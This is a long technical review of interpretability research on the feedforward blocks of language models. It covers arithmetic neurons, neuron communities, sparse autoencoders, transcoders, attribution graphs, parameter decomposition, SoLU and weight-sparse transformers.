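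In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. Asked what month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition step for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the stream from a question about months into an addition problem, the model often answered with the sum, such as 14, and never with a month.

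Researchers located a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the sum, then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose write vectors lay largely along those directions. The 28 neurons that met their threshold made up about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

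The 28 neurons fall into groups that represent the sum on "clocks" with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 hours. On the 10-hour clock, for instance, 22 is at 2 o'clock, the same position as 12 or 32. Each neuron writes an arrow on its group's clock face, and the arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum. The 100-hour clock could in principle distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but it puts neighbouring numbers only 3.6 degrees apart, while the 2-hour clock puts them on opposite sides.

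Two neurons make up the 2-hour clock. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Their write vectors point in almost the same direction in the subspace that represents the sum, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so their outputs point in opposite directions there. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours.

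For questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. The gating lets each of these neurons multiply information about the two numbers.

The two studies describe arithmetic differently, but some of the neurons they describe may be the same. For example, a neuron that promotes every number ending in 8 is a heuristic in one account and part of a 10-hour clock in the other. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one layer of one model. They probably missed some neurons for large sums, and they didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

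Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes to the answer to an addition problem almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its automated description is about years, such as those ending in 7, in texts about US presidents and history. A description based on top examples would therefore have missed much of the neuron's role in addition.

### Searching for groups of neurons in ordinary text

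All these studies began with a task that people had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues started from ordinary text instead. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly contributed to the same predictions, then asked what each group did.

1. *Score the neurons.* They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus some smaller collections. At the last token of each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, ignored the sign and recorded the top five neurons in each layer.
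2. *Connect them.* They linked two neurons if both made the list for the same prompt much more often than expected by chance.
3. *Group them.* An algorithm called Leiden divided the resulting network into "communities" of closely linked neurons. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. *Test the groups.* They ablated the communities on another ten million prompts.

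The second step corrects for chance because some neurons make the list very often. Two neurons that each appear on 10,000 of ten million lists would share about 10 by chance, so sharing 60 would be strong evidence of a connection. Two neurons that each appear on a million lists would share about 100,000 even if they were unrelated. The researchers also set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which made the list for more than 20% of prompts.

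The scores are plain gradients, without RelP's corrections. To check the method, Shilov and colleagues looked among the 40 top-scoring neurons in layer 18 for the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. They found 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

The gradient is still essential. In a smaller experiment, communities based on activation times gradient covered 9.94% of prompts under the tests described below. Those based on activation alone covered at most 2.74%, slightly less than communities with randomly shuffled neurons. A neuron's activation is therefore a poor indicator of whether the prediction depends on it.

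### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

Shilov and colleagues tested each community within some or all of the layers it spans. They left attention and the other layers intact, set neurons to zero at the last token, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

- *Necessity:* removing the community's neurons must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency:* removing all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must leave the prediction nearly unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
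- *Layer necessity:* removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons must again give a divergence of at least 0.7.

The test of layer necessity excludes layers whose neurons don't affect the prediction, because any small group of neurons in such a layer would seem sufficient to produce it.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and different ones would give a different count of successes. If a model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82%.

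### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not they had already linked the prompt to the community.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
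|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Keeping ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers preserves most predictions. Removing the six neurons changes the model's top word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial", while removing six random neurons has almost no effect.

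The result doesn't mean that ten neurons can produce the prediction on their own, because attention and the neurons in the other 26 layers were still working. They supply the meaning of the sentence, which the model needs to choose between "essential" and "orange".

The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except for the always-on ones. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. The neuron in layer 14 alone lowered it to 0.68, but removing any one of the six from the full set, including that one, barely changed the prediction. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20.

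Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*. The neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered. The scoring step can still find them because it selects the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however low their scores are.

Another community, with seven neurons, works differently. It copies a name that appeared earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised its divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

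### How many predictions do the communities explain?

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. This explanation is partial because it covers only what the neurons in those layers contribute.

| Layers that a single community must explain | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

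Some of this success is due to chance. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities but kept each community's size and layers, the shuffled communities still explained at least one layer for about 3% of prompts, about 7 percentage points less than the real ones. This 3% baseline doesn't apply to the figures for four or twelve layers, which are harder to reach by chance.

Small groups account for much of the coverage. Communities of at most 16 neurons explain at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts.

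Most communities have fairly simple functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function, and 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% suppressed or adjusted the probability of particular tokens, including a pair of neurons in layer 29 that suppresses the word "fraction". Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the communities explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. The researchers warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad.

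### Does setting neurons to zero distort the results?

Zero isn't a neutral value for every neuron, so zeroing thousands at once can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Arora and colleagues mention this risk, though their main conclusions also held when they repeated some of their tests with zeros instead of averages.

For communities, the objection weakens the evidence of necessity more than the evidence of sufficiency. An unnatural state could change the prediction and make a group of neurons look more important than it is. Such a state is much less likely to produce the original prediction by accident, so the divergence of 0.053 after removing about 86,000 neurons is hard to dismiss. If anything, zeroing probably makes some communities fail the sufficiency test when they should pass.

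One detail of the "an" results may reflect this problem. Removing only the six neurons changed the prediction more than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers (4.99 versus 3.15). Perhaps the remaining neurons promote words that fit the sentence but not the article, such as "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them, or perhaps the remaining neurons behave unusually without the six. Repeating the test with average activations would help distinguish these explanations.

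### The other 90%

For nearly 90% of prompts, no community passed the tests. Many of these predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons that each contribute a little, in which case no small group would be sufficient. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model has a few neurons dedicated to a function only if that function, like closing a bracket, is common and needs a precise answer.

But the method could also have missed many groups. It covered only the last token, so it couldn't find neurons that act earlier in the prompt. Each run of the grouping algorithm put a neuron in only one community, even if the neuron has several functions. Rare behaviours may not have occurred often enough to form links, and the gradient scores may have missed some neurons. The researchers also left out the last two layers, where the important neurons seemed less concentrated even for single prompts.

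If other layers compensate for the loss of the neurons being tested, the divergence stays below 0.7 and the prompt doesn't count as explained, even if those neurons have a clear role. Small groups of neurons could therefore explain more than 10.3% of predictions.

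## Do learned features describe the feedforward block better than its neurons do?

Shilov and colleagues could explain only about a tenth of predictions with small groups of neurons, perhaps because neurons are the wrong parts to group. Since 2023, many researchers have trained a second network to find better parts, usually called features. These features have mostly been easier to describe than neurons, but they only approximate what the block computes.

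### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the vector *a* of a layer's neuron activations and rewrites it as a sum of feature directions, using only a few of them for any one token. The toy models of superposition suggest why this might work: if a layer represents many rare features as overlapping directions, only a few are present at once. The SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d.$$

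The encoder $W_e$ gives each feature an activation $f_i$, and the matching column of the decoder $W_d$ is the feature's direction. The directions have length 1. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (2, 2), the biases are zero, and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct the activations with the first two features at 2 each, for a penalty of 4λ, or with the third alone at 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ. The penalty therefore favours the third, which is correct if the model has a feature in that direction. But if the first neuron represents "French" and the second "legal", the penalty still favours a combined "French legal"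 feature, even though the model has no such feature.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test on a feedforward layer. The team used a one-layer Transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion of the neurons' activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features, of which 460 never or almost never activated. They avoided more powerful methods because these might find features that the model itself can't access. An SAE detects each feature with one read vector and a ReLU, much as a neuron would.

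One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The researchers also found a closely matching feature (correlation 0.91) in a second model trained from different random weights.

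### Blind ratings of features and neurons

To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the paper's authors rated 162 units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. Each unit could score up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the interpretation fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the words the unit promoted, and 3 for how specific it was.

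The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The annotator scored each range of a feature's activations separately, and the median range scored 12. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Claude, Anthropic's language model, used descriptions of the units to judge which tokens they promoted, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

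The difference in the human ratings is too large to dismiss, though the ratings came from one annotator with a stake in the result. It is less clear whether the difference holds in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 900 times as many neurons as the model studied, so its features may not have to share neurons as much.

The features also left out part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the feedforward block provides. An SAE with 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, reduced this loss to 5.5%.

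### Why the computation stays hidden

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. Understanding the block also requires knowing how the features before it produce the features after it, and SAEs help less with that. In a replication that Anthropic published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found that 92% of features were spread densely over the neurons and only 4% were each well explained by a single neuron. A connection between two features therefore usually runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

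Suppose an earlier feature for Polish surnames adds 1 to the inputs of two ReLU neurons. Suppose also that a later feature's activation is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, plus a constant large enough to keep the result positive. The surname feature's effect on the later feature then depends on the rest of the text.

| Input to neuron 1 without the surname feature | Input to neuron 2 without it | Effect of the surname feature |
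|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | +1 |
| −3 | 2 | −1 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 |

The connection has no fixed strength, or even a fixed sign. With thousands of neurons there are far too many on-off patterns to list. A gradient-based score has the same problem, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain. If *z* is the earlier feature's activation, *z′* the later one's and *y* the block's output, the score is

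$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active, so a score from one text doesn't describe the block's general behaviour.

### Imitating the block from input to output

A *transcoder* avoids the problem by replacing the neurons altogether. It has the form of a classic feedforward block, but is much wider, and it learns to predict the original block's output from the block's input:

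$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$L = \lVert \text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads the stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. If feature *i* has decoder vector $d_i$ and feature *j* in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$, then *i* directly contributes

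$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the input of *j*, leaving out normalisation. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product does not.

This dot product is the same kind of virtual weight that connects two neurons. So ReLU neurons already had fixed connections, and the transcoder gives the same property to learned features, which are usually easier to interpret.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about features from the model's fixed weights alone. They computed the dot product of an early-layer feature's encoder vector in GPT-2 Small with every token embedding. The highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames. They then tried to interpret a later-layer feature without looking at any text that activated it. Working backwards through the connections, they found contributions from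 features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this by looking at the examples that activated it most strongly.

Dunefsky and colleagues blindly compared 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from a Pythia model, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The difference is small, but it suggests that training transcoders to imitate the feedforward block doesn't make their features harder to interpret.

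They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. When they kept only a few units in one layer, features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, because it promoted all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder didn't fully match the original block. They had ranked the units by how much their activations varied between prompts, which may have put the neurons at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues later ranked neurons by their effect on the output and found neuron circuits about as small as those made of SAE features.

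### One feature for many layers

A transcoder for each layer still gives long chains when a model strengthens the same signal repeatedly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened them with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the output of that layer and every later one. Its reconstruction of the feedforward output at layer ℓ is

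$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k\to\ell}\, z_k,$$

where $z_k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*. Each feature thus has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Suppose the first layer detects "Copenhagen" and adds 1 along some direction. The second layer reads this 1 and adds another 1, and the third reads the total of 2 and adds 2. Single-layer transcoders would need a chain of three features. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that adds 1, 1 and 2 in the three layers, for the same total of 4.

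The two versions behave differently if an attention head subtracts 2 just before the third layer. In the original model, the third layer then reads zero and adds nothing, leaving a total of 0. The cross-layer feature still adds 2 at that layer because its third contribution was already fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues compared single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer and shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But it omitted an interaction that appeared with the single-layer transcoders, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If this interaction also occurs in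 the original model, the cross-layer account is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

### The replacement model and its error terms

A *replacement model* uses the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction in place of every feedforward block. Attention works as before, but each layer receives the accumulated errors of the layers below it. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two models' choices would probably match more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

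To study a single prompt, researchers add back the part of the block's output that the transcoder misses. If a block writes (2, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.8, 1.1), an *error node* supplies the difference, (0.2, −0.1). The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original output exactly, but only because they added the errors back.

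With these quantities frozen, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as connections between nodes. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to features that promote the words' first letters, and those contribute to features that promote "DAG".

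A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the less influential nodes usually makes it about ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of nodes may remain. Freezing attention also means the graph can't show why the model attended to a particular word. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not how the model found the name by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

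### How much does the error hide?

Learned features leave part of the computation unexplained, which is the most direct criticism of them. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs represent this error as error nodes, which have no incoming connections, so a researcher can't trace their causes. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

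Larger dictionaries (the usual name for sets of learned features) reduce the error, and Ameisen and colleagues found that their features also became easier to interpret. They can propose a mechanism without a perfect reconstruction because they can test it by changing features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs. One layer later, the effects in the corrected replacement and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, so the graphs are better evidence about single steps than about long chains of steps.

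Even a small reconstruction error wouldn't guarantee that a transcoder had learned the right mechanism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for all four layers of a small language model to preserve its final predictions. Some were trained with inputs from the original model, and in that setting the best raised the loss by only 0.18. When each layer instead received the output of the replaced layers below it, the loss rose by about 3. Together, the transcoders had learned to produce the right predictions in the first setting without copying what each block does. Most transcoders are trained to copy each block's output, which gives them less room for this kind of compensation.

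### Do different dictionaries agree?

If features are real parts of a model, training the dictionary again should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each type of transcoder on their model with five random seeds. They matched each feature with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Type of transcoder | Trained to copy each block's output | Trained to preserve the final prediction |
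|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

A score of 1 would mean the runs found identical directions. The best matches among 4,000 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would average about 0.13, so even the worst transcoders agreed far more than chance would predict. How much a dictionary varies between runs depends heavily on how researchers train it, and the usual objective of copying each block gives the most consistent results.

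Changing the dictionary's size causes a different kind of disagreement. A larger SAE or transcoder often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call *feature splitting*. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger. One of the SAEs from *Towards Monosemanticity* had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

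The invented "French legal" feature shows how the sparsity penalty can encourage splitting. But Bricken and colleagues suggest that some narrow features may be real. A model could benefit from a feature specifically for "the" in physics texts, because the words likely to follow it there aren't simply those that usually follow "the" plus those common in physics.

Splitting makes general mechanisms harder to see in either case. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. So they group related features by hand, which makes the graph readable but relies on judgements that another researcher might make differently.

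### SAEs trained on random Transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether SAEs get good interpretability scores only when a model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

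In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that the random version scored above chance because it still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to describe.

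The features themselves did differ: in the trained models, those in later layers depended less on particular tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others.

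The experiments by Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, though they used the residual stream and so don't directly test SAEs trained on feedforward neurons. Evidence about what features do is stronger. For example, Bricken and colleagues' SAE wasn't trained on the model's outputs, yet raising the Arabic feature's activation made the model write Arabic script. Random structure in the activations would be unlikely to have that effect.

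### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Parameter decomposition* looks for a model's parts in its weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The remainder Δ should be small and unnecessary.

Splitting a block into neurons is a special case of decomposing its weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Suppose two neurons have read vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). One split has a piece for each neuron. Another has a piece that reads the first coordinate and sends twice its value to both neurons, and a piece that reads the second coordinate and sends its value to the first neuron and the negative of its value to the second. Both splits add up to the same matrix. If the first coordinate means "French" and the second "legal", the second split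 has one piece for each feature, even though both features affect both neurons. A decomposition can also have more pieces than the block has neurons, which it would need if features are in superposition.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method also minimizes the number of pieces each prediction needs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier ways of doing this. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split the network into components, each as large as the network itself, and kept the few with the highest attribution scores for each input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used the simpler pieces in the formula and trained a second network to predict which ones mattered.

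Bushnaq and colleagues' newer version also searches for combinations of ablations that would expose a mistake. For each token, the second network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, removing any fraction of the piece should leave the prediction unchanged, no matter how much of the other unimportant pieces is also removed. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so neither counts as unimportant.

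This rule also discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one useful piece with three full copies, each needed in a different context, leaving all three in place would triple the output. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when they made eight times as many available.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers. The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 were important for a typical token. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the researchers ignored pieces with very low importance, the rest were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder features.

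The decomposition of the feedforward blocks was also more stable than the transcoders trained to preserve predictions. It raised the loss by about 0.3 to 0.4 whether or not the layers below had been replaced. A weakness of this comparison is that, going by the settings the paper lists, the decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on only 500 million.

Some of the old problems remain. The directions in different runs had average similarities of only about 0.5, well below those of standard single-layer transcoders. A longer search for harmful ablations could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that ruined the predictions. The KL divergence rose from 0.83 with 20 search steps to 40.2 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method should be more robust, though they don't want complete robustness, since such a search can exploit harmless noise.

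The neurons' nonlinearities also still separate the pieces that feed them from the pieces that read from them, so knowing which pieces a prediction needs doesn't explain how those pieces interact inside the block. The researchers have only preliminary results on these interactions, and the method has therefore not yet solved the problem that led others from SAEs to transcoders.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation that decomposition takes. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large extra component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that processes CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the full model. In a 12-layer model, they removed or changed memorised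 sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

### Comparing the four kinds of parts

Learned features were easier to interpret than neurons in the direct comparisons by Bricken and colleagues and by Ameisen and colleagues. Neurons still describe the block more exactly, because adding up all their outputs leaves no error. The errors in the table can't be ranked, since they come from different models and measure different things.

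| Part | What it explains | Example of training cost | Example of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The block's exact computation, in parts that may each have several roles | None | None if all neurons are kept |
| SAE features | Which features are present in the activations, but not how the block computes them | 8 billion activation vectors for one layer of 512 neurons | 21% of the block's benefit lost with 4,096 features, 5.5% with 131,072 |
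| Transcoder features | An approximation of how the block turns its input into its output | For cross-layer transcoders, an estimated 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 for a 9-billion-parameter one | Reconstruction error of 11.5% in an 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Parameter components | Which parts of the weights a prediction needs, but not how they interact through the neurons | About 13 billion tokens for a 67-million-parameter model | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 when only the important pieces are kept |

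## Can a model be built so that its feedforward block is easier to read?

Researchers fit SAEs, transcoders and parameter decompositions to a model after training it. They can also change the feedforward block before training, so that the model's own neurons or weights are easier to interpret. This avoids reconstruction error, but the redesigned model may perform worse, and what researchers learn from it may not hold for ordinary models.

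### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Here *x* holds the inputs to all the neurons in a block. The softmax weights add up to 1 and strongly favour the largest inputs, so a neuron with a large input suppresses the others. With four neurons, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it has a neuron to itself.

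Some of the researchers then examined each of 600 neurons for a minute or two, without knowing which came from SoLU models. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be chance.

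On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step right after SoLU recovered almost all of the lost performance, but may also have let the model keep features that SoLU seemed to discourage. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it enlarges a vector whose values are all small. The table compares a feature on one neuron with a feature spread over four.

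| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

A feature spread across many neurons looks negligible after SoLU, but LayerNorm then rescales its vector to the same length as that of a feature concentrated in one neuron. Later layers receive these rescaled values, while the researchers were interpreting the values before LayerNorm, where they could easily have missed the spread feature. Because LayerNorm rescales the whole vector together, the spread feature can get through only when no neuron has a much larger activation.

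One researcher checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words than before. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The recovery in performance fits the same explanation, but LayerNorm may also have made training easier, which was why it was originally added. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because it covers only strong activations, and SoLU could make those look cleaner without making the neuron monosemantic.

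Some of the findings carry over to ordinary models. Both the SoLU models and ordinary Pythia models have neurons for compound words in their early layers, but the Pythia neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases, which makes them harder to interpret than the SoLU ones.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares SoLU models and ordinary models more directly, by using a trained linear map to connect the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another. Performance dropped more when the early layers came from a SoLU model and the later layers from an ordinary model than the other way round. The two designs therefore seem to represent information differently, even when they do equally well on standard tests.

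### Removing most of the connections

Barez and colleagues argue that the LayerNorm problem is a reason to constrain the whole network, since a model can get around a constraint on one step. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. They gradually reduced how many they kept, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This also gives those coordinates a special status that they lack in an ordinary stream.

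The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every activation outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

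1. In the first feedforward block, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly trace it without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits were harder to trace. The main components of one that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and some nodes in these models are still polysemantic.

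Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A weight may also have different functions in different texts, so a clear role in one task doesn't show what it does in others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one feedforward weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else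 could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture and training text | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two models trained on stories, sparsity made reliable rules about six times as common, but more than 90% of the sparse model's remaining weights still had no reliable rule.

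Gao and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that we can learn about ordinary models from their circuits. The first comes from the bracket circuit, which averages a signal over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. Ordinary models could fail for a different reason, but researchers would have been unlikely to make this prediction without the circuit.

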